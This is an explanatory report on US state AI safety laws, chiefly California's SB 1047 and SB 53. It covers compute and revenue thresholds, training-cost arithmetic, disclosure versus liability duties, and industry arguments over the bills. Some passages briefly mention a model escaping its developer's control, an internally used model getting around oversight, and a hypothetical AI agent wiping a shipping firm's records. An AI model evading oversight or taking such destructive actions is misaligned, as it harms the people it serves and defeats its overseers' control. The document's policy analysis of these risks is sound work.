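# Disclosure Rules and Strict Liability in State AI Safety Law: Which Models and Developers Are Covered

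## How a state AI safety law decides whom it covers and what they owe

State AI safety laws govern the largest general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that build them. These laws address rare and very large harms, such as expert help in making a biological weapon, a cyberattack an AI system carries out on its own, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Three states have such a law. California enacted the first in September 2025, and New York followed that December. Illinois became the third on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

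States are regulating AI where Congress has not. In the summer of 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI rules, which returned attention to state legislatures, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). Federal law can still preempt, or displace, state law. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody in Congress had formally introduced it when Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) appeared in December.

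In every state AI safety law, the legislature has to set the scope, meaning which models and developers the law covers, and the duty, meaning what a covered developer has to do and what it pays if it fails to do it or if someone gets hurt. These are separate decisions, so the number of companies a law covers doesn't determine how heavy their duty is.

### Scope: which models and which developers

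Legislatures define coverage by things they can count, rather than by a term like "dangerous models", because a developer needs to know whether a law covers it before it spends money on a model. California's SB 53, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, is typical. It defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general-purpose output and the ability to adapt to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more obligations.

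SB 53 also requires a yearly review of these definitions. The criteria include whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply, whether the answer is simple to work out, and whether outsiders can check it. These criteria are a decent test of any scope rule.

A threshold based on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, gives developers good advance notice of whether a law will cover the model, because engineers settle its size and its data before a big run begins. Outsiders have more difficulty checking whether a model crosses the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. All three models above 10^26 came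 out in 2025, which probably reflects what companies disclose more than what they train.

Revenue is easier to verify, but it describes the company and not the model. A laboratory with billions from investors and few customers would fall below a revenue threshold. AB 1, a California bill from December 2026, uses research spending instead. Its strongest requirements would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Other bills use the cost of computing, which changes with the price of chips.

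Most of these laws also address only harm above a minimum size. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk that a chatbot will give one person bad medical advice falls outside that definition, however large the model.

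### Duty: disclosure, inspection, care and payment

The lightest duty is disclosure, which requires the developer to write and publish a safety framework (a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk) and report serious incidents to the state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch" because it requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk but sets no standard for doing it well. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that regulating too early may lock in bad policy while regulating late leaves people unprotected, so the law first generates evidence about the risks for later policy to build on.

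Inspection goes further because someone other than the developer does the checking. Illinois requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside the large companies.

The other two duties concern harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of accident law, and a party that falls short of it is negligent. Suppose a developer skips a routine test for hacking ability, and criminals then use its model to shut down a hospital's network. The hospital can recover its losses if it proves that a reasonable developer would have run the test and prevented the attack. Much of the dispute would be over what a reasonable developer does, and the field is so young that it has little settled custom to cite.

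Strict liability removes that dispute, because the same hospital would recover even if the developer had run every test known to the field, so long as the hospital proved that the model caused the damage. American courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives and to keeping wild animals. Rhode Island's bills raise the economic question of whether strict liability would give AI developers better incentives than negligence does.

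Someone also has to enforce the duty, either a regulator or the injured party. A regulator can seek a fine even if no one was harmed, and the money goes to the state. For example, if a large developer released a frontier model in California without the required safety report, the state could seek a civil penalty, which SB 53 caps at $1 million. In a private lawsuit, the injured party sues and keeps the money. If an AI agent wiped a shipping firm's records, the firm could sue the agent's developer for the cost of rebuilding them.

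A $1 million penalty under a disclosure law is 0.2% of the revenue that makes a developer "large" in California. A successful liability claim for $1 billion in damage would be a thousand times that penalty. This is why the liability bills have met a different sort of resistance than the disclosure laws have, even where both cover much the same companies.

A light-touch law gives victims no new right to sue, but they can still sue under ordinary negligence law. A developer's published safety framework may even serve as evidence in such a case, since it records what the developer considered careful. Only a liability shield, a rule that protects developers from some lawsuits if they meet stated conditions, would remove that option.

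### Counting the operations

The 10^26 threshold in these laws is a total number of operations rather than a number of operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because engineers abbreviate the first as FLOP and the second as FLOP/s, and even CSIS describes the threshold as a rate.

For the usual kind of language model, a short formula gives the total to a good approximation:

**C = 6 × N × D**

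Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, each about three-quarters of an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four.

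Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the way to the line. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens lands on the other side:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

Size alone doesn't decide the matter. The 400-billion-parameter model would also cross 10^26 if its developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens.

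Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, process each token with only a small part of the network. For these models, N counts only the parameters used for a given token, called active parameters. A sparse model with 1 trillion total parameters but 50 billion active ones would need only 6 × 10^24 operations for the same 20 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the figure above. Two models with a trillion total parameters each can therefore fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

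The formula also covers only the main training run, while the count under SB 53 includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications by the developer. The 400-billion-parameter model would need another 6.4 × 10^25 operations to reach the threshold, about 1.8 times its original run. That would have seemed far-fetched in 2023, but it seems less so now that developers put a growing share of their computing into reinforcement learning. There, the model must also generate much of the text it learns from, so 6 × N × D gives too low a figure.

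### What 10^26 operations cost

To put a price on a training run, divide the operations by the useful speed of one chip, convert the seconds into hours, and multiply by the hourly rent. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour that comes to about $139 million. A developer with 20,000 chips would need roughly 145 days.

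Both the speed and the price are illustrative. The speed roughly fits the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, running at 40% of its rated peak. Newer chips are more than twice as fast but rent for more, so using them cuts the hours by more than it cuts the bill. The price of $2 an hour is low for late 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40% by about April. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53. At the same speed, 10^26 operations would cost about $190 million at the transaction price and $245 million at the advertised rate.

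No one can infer the cost of training AI from the price of using it. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rental prices and AI token prices moved in opposite directions over the year.

Under a law with a cost threshold, the hourly price of compute can determine whether a model is covered. A training run of 6 × 10^25 operations costs $83 million at $2 an hour and $114 million at $2.74. A $100 million threshold would cover the model only at the higher price, although the model is identical. A fixed compute threshold of 10^26 operations avoids this problem, but the price of reaching it changes, so over time it may cover companies much smaller than the ones legislators had in mind.

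### Models made from other models

These thresholds fit a company that trains one model from scratch and keeps it on its own servers, but much AI development doesn't work that way.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small, specialised dataset. It takes relatively little compute. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on a billion more tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or one part in 15,000 of the original run. Yet fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal and can remove the original developer's safeguards. The result is a derivative model, and a law has to specify whether the original developer or whoever altered the model is responsible for it.

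Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computing. An 8-billion-parameter model that learns from 2 trillion tokens of such output uses about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the usual threshold. New York's legislators at first included distilled models in their bill but later removed them. CSIS points out that a statute naming one technique would miss small, powerful models that other techniques may produce.

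Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them, watch how people use them or switch off a copy. Under SB 53, making a model available to others for use, modification or copying counts as deploying it, so a developer that publishes a model's weights has deployed the model. Disclosure is no harder for this developer than for any other, but it could face liability claims over versions it never saw.

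### Where the 10^26 line came from

The 10^26 threshold dates from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of powerful models report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It left the Secretary to define which models had to be reported. Until then, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

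President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. By then, California's SB 1047 had already used the order's operations threshold in 2024, adding a cost test of $100 million. SB 53 kept the threshold but replaced the cost test with the revenue test for large developers. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same combination, and Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 omits the order's lower threshold for biological models. Michigan's pending bill, HB 4668, uses spending instead of operations, with thresholds of over $5 million of computing on one model and over $100 million across a developer's models in the previous 12 months.

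A temporary federal reporting threshold became the usual boundary of state AI safety law. It had the advantage of already existing, and companies knew how to calculate whether a model met it. Whether it identifies the models most likely to do harm is disputed.

The table lists the main laws and bills, with the year each bill first passed or, if it never passed, the year it was introduced.

| Law or bill | State | Year | Status |
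|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | 2024 | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | California | 2025 | Enacted |
| RAISE Act | New York | 2025 | Enacted, then amended |
| SB 315 | Illinois | 2026 | Enacted |
| AB 1 (ASSURE Act) | California | 2026 | Introduced |
| Strict liability bills | Rhode Island | From 2025 | Not enacted |
| ARCH Act | None | – | Model bill |
| SB 3444 | Illinois | 2026 | Not enacted |
| SB 813 | California | 2025 | Not enacted |

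## California's SB 1047: a duty of care for models costing over $100 million

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Rhode Island legislators later reused its definition of a covered model.

The bill went well beyond disclosure, though Senator Scott Wiener called it "a light touch, commonsense measure" in a statement quoted in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one.

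### The coverage definition, draft by draft

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no dollar threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare models.

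The performance test was meant to cover newer models that, because of better training methods, matched older ones with too few operations to meet a fixed threshold. But a developer can only estimate benchmark scores before a training run starts, while it can calculate the number of operations. The California Legislature's April 8 draft made the comparison more definite by tying it to the performance of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As training methods improved, cheaper and cheaper models would have met that standard.

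The California Legislature's June 5 draft dropped the performance test. To be covered, a model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. Both conditions stayed in the bill through its final version, but the rule for fine-tuned models kept changing.

| Text (2024) | Models trained from scratch | Fine-tuned models | What the developer had to show |
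|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Derivatives of the original | It could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability |
| April 8 | Over 10^26 operations, or enough computing to match a 2024 model of that size | Derivatives of the original | The same |
| June 5 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | No longer derivatives if fine-tuning used over 25% of the original's compute | "Reasonable assurance" |
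| June 18, committee version | The same | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Final, August | The same | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations if also over $10 million | "Reasonable care" |

Under the 25% rule, a company fine-tuning someone else's model might not know how much compute the original took, so the June 5 draft required the original developer to supply that information. Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which made this disclosure unnecessary and had no dollar floor. In July, Anthropic (2024), the developer of Claude, asked for a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The legislature adopted only the $10 million threshold.

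The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) based the $100 million threshold on the cost of training compute, priced at average cloud rates when training began. A company that owned its chips would have used the same rates, and salaries and data didn't count. The developer would have had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost itself.

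The $100 million test mattered mostly as protection against the bill spreading to smaller companies as computing got cheaper. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100 chips, which cost more than $100 million in total if the price per chip-hour is above $1.44. Above that price, the operations threshold decides which models are covered. At lower prices the dollar threshold decides, so at $1 an hour a developer could have used 1.44 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

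The $10 million test for fine-tuning mattered much less. On the same chips, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, which cost $42 million at $2 an hour. The price would have to fall below 48 cents an hour to bring the total under $10 million.

The $10 million figure also left a gap for inexpensive fine-tuning. The final text defined a "covered model derivative" to include a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards was not a covered model or, under this provision, a derivative. This looks like a drafting error. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's supporters, describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The original developer would still have had to protect its model against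 "unsafe post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning.

### Who could change the thresholds

The bill set both thresholds for computing operations until January 1, 2027. From then on, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set them by regulation and updated them every year. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community, academics and safety experts, would have had to approve each change. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

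The agency could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. Even if it had lowered the operations threshold a hundredfold, the bill would not have covered a model that cost $50 million to train. Anthropic had wanted the agency to be able only to raise the operations threshold, so that it could not expand the bill's coverage.

### What a covered developer had to do

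Under the bill, a developer had to do two things before training a model: secure it against theft and misuse, and build the ability to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model the developer controlled. The shutdown duty did not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

The bill also required the developer to write a safety framework, which it called a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, how its tests accounted for later modification of the model, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol's requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. The developer had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

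Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer couldn't release the model or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance.

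Critical harm covered four kinds of event:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- the same level of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, where a person who did the same thing would be guilty of a serious crime
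- other harms of comparable severity

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for what a reader did with information its model repeated from a textbook.

From January 1, 2026, a developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would also have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, such as stolen model weights or a model acting on its own in a way that made critical harm more likely. The bill would have protected employees who reported violations.

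The last set of duties applied to companies that rent out computing power. When a customer bought enough to train a covered model, the provider had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer planned to train one. It had to keep its records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's training runs and models. But these checks applied only to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at the precision common in training. A cluster a fifth of that size could still train a covered model in about five months, so a provider could have rented one out without having to check the customer's identity.

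### Why it was not strict liability

SB 1047 would mainly have required developers to take reasonable care and avoid unreasonable risk. It did not impose strict liability, so a developer that met all its duties would have owed nothing under the bill even if its model later helped someone kill thousands of people.

Some duties allowed no excuses. A developer that reported an incident on the fifth day, for example, would have broken the law even if it had good reasons for the delay. Most filing deadlines work the same way, and such a rule is far narrower than one making developers pay for every catastrophe.

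The standard of care changed more than any other part of the bill. In the February draft, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A developer that made this determination was exempt from most of the other duties but had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

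By June 5 the determination was optional and had been renamed the "limited duty exemption". The developer needed only reasonable assurance, which the draft defined as less than full or practical certainty. The Assembly committee then removed the exemption, so developers had the full set of duties for every covered model. In August, reasonable care replaced reasonable assurance.

The bill's focus shifted from the model in the February draft to the developer's conduct in the final version. Suppose a company runs every biological-weapons test its competitors use and finds nothing, and a year later a researcher uses a new technique to get dangerous instructions out of the model. Under the February wording, the dispute would be over whether the company could ever have ruled that out, while under the final wording it would be over whether the company tested as well as a sensible developer would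 have. The February draft didn't impose strict liability either, since liability under it depended on whether the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks.

To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer could have won or lost whether its protocol was average or unusual.

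The bill's standard of care was old, but the Attorney General's power to enforce it against AI developers was new, and the final text also voided contract terms that shifted liability under the bill onto customers. California already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care", as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis, and supporters argued that the bill only clarified this duty. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that the bill created new civil liability, because contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims for purely financial losses, and because the state gained new penalties.

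### Who could sue, and a worked penalty

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching its safety duties, and he or she could seek damages as well as penalties. Victims kept their existing rights to sue but gained no new ones.

A developer could face a civil penalty only for a violation on or after January 1, 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach the $500 million threshold. The June draft had instead allowed penalties for any violation, but injunctions only after harm or an imminent threat. The final text put no such condition on injunctions, so a court could have ordered a developer to change its practices before any harm occurred.

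The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for each later one. For a model with $100 million of compute:

First violation: 10% × $100 million = $10 million

Each later violation: 30% × $100 million = $30 million

Three violations could therefore have cost a developer up to $70 million, with maximums of $10 million for the first and $30 million for each of the others. These are the lowest maximums for a model trained from scratch, because the bill covered such a model only if it cost more than $100 million to train. For a $1 billion training run, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53's cap is $1 million per violation.

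The February draft based the penalty percentages on all development costs except labour. Compute cost is narrower and easier to check. For a covered fine-tune, the bill doesn't settle whether the base is only the fine-tuning or also includes the original training run. For a $10 million fine-tune of a $500 million model, the first penalty would be $1 million if only the fine-tuning counts and $51 million if both count.

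Even a $10 million penalty is only 2% of $500 million in damage, the scale of harm the bill addressed. Most of the financial deterrent would have come from damages, which the Attorney General could seek under the bill and victims could seek under ordinary negligence law.

### The case for the bill and the case against

Anthropic made the most detailed argument for the bill's approach, although it was critical at first and said in a July letter that it would support SB 1047 only if the legislature made large changes. It argued that a court would rightly not blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on a laptop, because the maker can't prevent that. But Anthropic said an AI developer can train a model to refuse, so it should investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

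In the same letter, Anthropic opposed what it called "pre-harm enforcement", meaning state lawsuits over the content of safety plans before anyone is hurt. Anthropic had spent months on its own safety framework and still found many ambiguities when first applying it to a product, so it argued that a state agency could easily require the wrong things. It wanted developers to be free to write their own plans, and to share liability if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe.

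In August, the legislature amended the bill to drop the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, limit penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat, and make the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to reasonable care. It kept the checks by compute providers and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. Anthropic valued the requirement to be honest about safety plans, because nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its own. It still worried about injunctions before any harm, and about auditors having to judge something as vague as reasonable care.

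Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, argued that SB 1047 would hurt small companies. In an August 2 letter, the firm said that many startups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, and that executives would have to certify uncertain risks under penalty of perjury. Wiener answered that the dollar thresholds would exempt most smaller startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

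The amendments that followed the letter removed the perjury clause and added the $10 million floor. The letter was also partly wrong about the thresholds. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded it, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4, but the figures for those models were for their original training. The point about funding is stronger, because the duties in SB 1047 depended on the cost of the model and not the size of the company. A young company that spent $100 million on computing for one model would have had the same duties as Google.

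SB 1047 would also have been harder on open-weight developers. The bill didn't require them to shut down copies they no longer controlled, but it did require them to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause critical harm. Because they couldn't cut off users after release, they would have had to get their safeguards right beforehand.

OpenAI (2024) made a different objection, about who should regulate. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, it argued that weapons risks are a national security matter, that the federal government has the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That was a slight overstatement, since OpenAI objected to the role of the Attorney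 General and the new board, but it didn't argue that any particular safety measure was unworkable.

Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Later events have supported that doubt. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 five months after OpenAI cited it as evidence of federal progress. The bill itself drew on federal expertise by requiring developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the state's own guidance to be consistent with it.

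### Newsom's veto

Newsom did not accept OpenAI's argument. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of September 29 (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected to the bill's criteria for which models it covered.

Newsom argued that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them.

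SB 1047 did leave a gap in its coverage of small models. A model trained on biological data might help someone make a weapon even if its training used a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, but the bill, unlike Executive Order 14110, had no lower threshold for such models. The bill's early performance test would have covered some cheaper general-purpose models, but the legislature dropped that test in June to make the rule clearer. The gap is a reason to extend the law to more models, but it doesn't show that the largest ones should go without rules. The veto message gave no example of a small model that was already as dangerous as the largest ones.

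The argument about harmless uses is weaker. SB 1047 placed its duties on the model's developer, not on a restaurant that used the model to write menus. The developer would have tested the model for dangerous abilities because anyone with access might try to use them, however harmless the restaurant's use was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that if developers can build systems unsafely and the law restricts only their uses, nobody can enforce those restrictions on users or on the systems themselves. Rules based on use do suit some risks, such as a hospital relying on a faulty diagnosis, because a regulator can inspect the hospital, but they do little about a criminal who hides what the model is for.

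Newsom also wanted rules to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. When he vetoed the bill, he announced that several academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, would head a review of the risks and capabilities of leading models.

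## California's SB 53: disclosure duties in two tiers

The review that Newsom announced when he vetoed SB 1047 became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. A few weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53, until then a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, to follow the group's advice. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the new version as the first law in the country to require transparency from the largest AI companies. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

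SB 53 kept the earlier bill's safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It left out the duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the checks on companies that rent out computing power. Most of the law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to JD Supra's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

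### Who falls in each tier

SB 53's basic duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning one with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The full duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The operations count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold in stages. Say a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning before release. The company isn't yet a frontier developer. If it adds another 2 × 10^25 for the next version, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the company becomes one, although no single run reached the threshold.

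SB 53's coverage is less clear when a company builds on someone else's model. A startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations has a model above the threshold. But in AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing "the person has used, or intends to use", and the startup has used only a small fraction of the total. The better reading is probably that SB 53 doesn't cover the startup. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups also wanted the bill to state that the original developer's duties don't extend to versions that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The enacted definitions contain no such statement.

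The revenue test uses the whole corporate group's revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large in January 2027. One that earns $50 million but belongs to a $10 billion company is already large. A company with $3 billion in revenue whose biggest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under either tier.

### What each tier owes

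| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | – | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Report with each new model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state | The same |
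| Risk from internal use of models | – | Send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against covered employees | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |

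A smaller developer could fit the basic report that must accompany each new model on half a page, and would not have to mention risk. Developers in either tier can put the required information in a system card, a document many of them already publish with new models.

The law's central requirement for large developers is a framework describing how the company approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

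Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The trade groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, though the statute lets a developer amend its report later. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct any violation before facing a penalty.

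Developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if they fail to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow their own framework. But the penalty clause names only large frontier developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but that clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

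### What "light-touch" means here

SB 53 lists the subjects a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to write about each. For instance, the developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but one that wrote that it seldom used any would comply. However, the developer must follow the framework once it is published.

A large developer that releases a model without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon breaks the law if its framework promised that check. If the framework promised only to consider biological risks where appropriate, the developer probably hasn't broken the law.

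That gives a developer a reason to promise less. To discourage this, SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can still legally weaken its framework, but the public can see the change. Anthropic, which supported the bill, was more worried about what would happen without it. In a letter that the committee reproduces, it argued that competition could give laboratories growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a legal requirement would stop them from gaining an advantage by doing so.

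The July version of the bill already let only the Attorney General sue for penalties, and the final law gives victims no new claim. It also does not require developers to be able to switch their models off. In July the committee proposed only that developers disclose whether they could do so, and the list of subjects in the enacted law does not include that disclosure.

### How the bill narrowed in 2025

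The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes a bill much less demanding than SB 1047. The bill was even less demanding by the time of the committee's second hearing, on September 11.

| Provision | July, with the committee's amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | $100 million for any duties | $500 million for the full duties, none for the basic ones |
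| Changes to the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
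| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Wiener's July 8 text had no revenue test. The committee added the $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The September amendments raised the threshold to $500 million but again applied the basic duties to smaller frontier developers. The committee reasoned that better-resourced companies could carry stricter obligations while every frontier developer met a minimum.

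The working group had advised against thresholds based on a company's size. It warned that they could miss small firms with powerful models, giving the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example, and could catch big companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The trade groups quoted this advice against the bill, although they wrote as if developers under $500 million had no duties at all. The compute threshold excludes most of those big companies, since a bank trying out AI won't train a model with 10^26 operations, but it doesn't stop the size test from missing small firms with powerful models.

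In July the committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits of whether developers were following their own plans. The audits were to start in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the legislature later removed the requirement. In September the committee acknowledged that the requirement had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The only reason the committee gave for this and the other cuts was "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025) wrote in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

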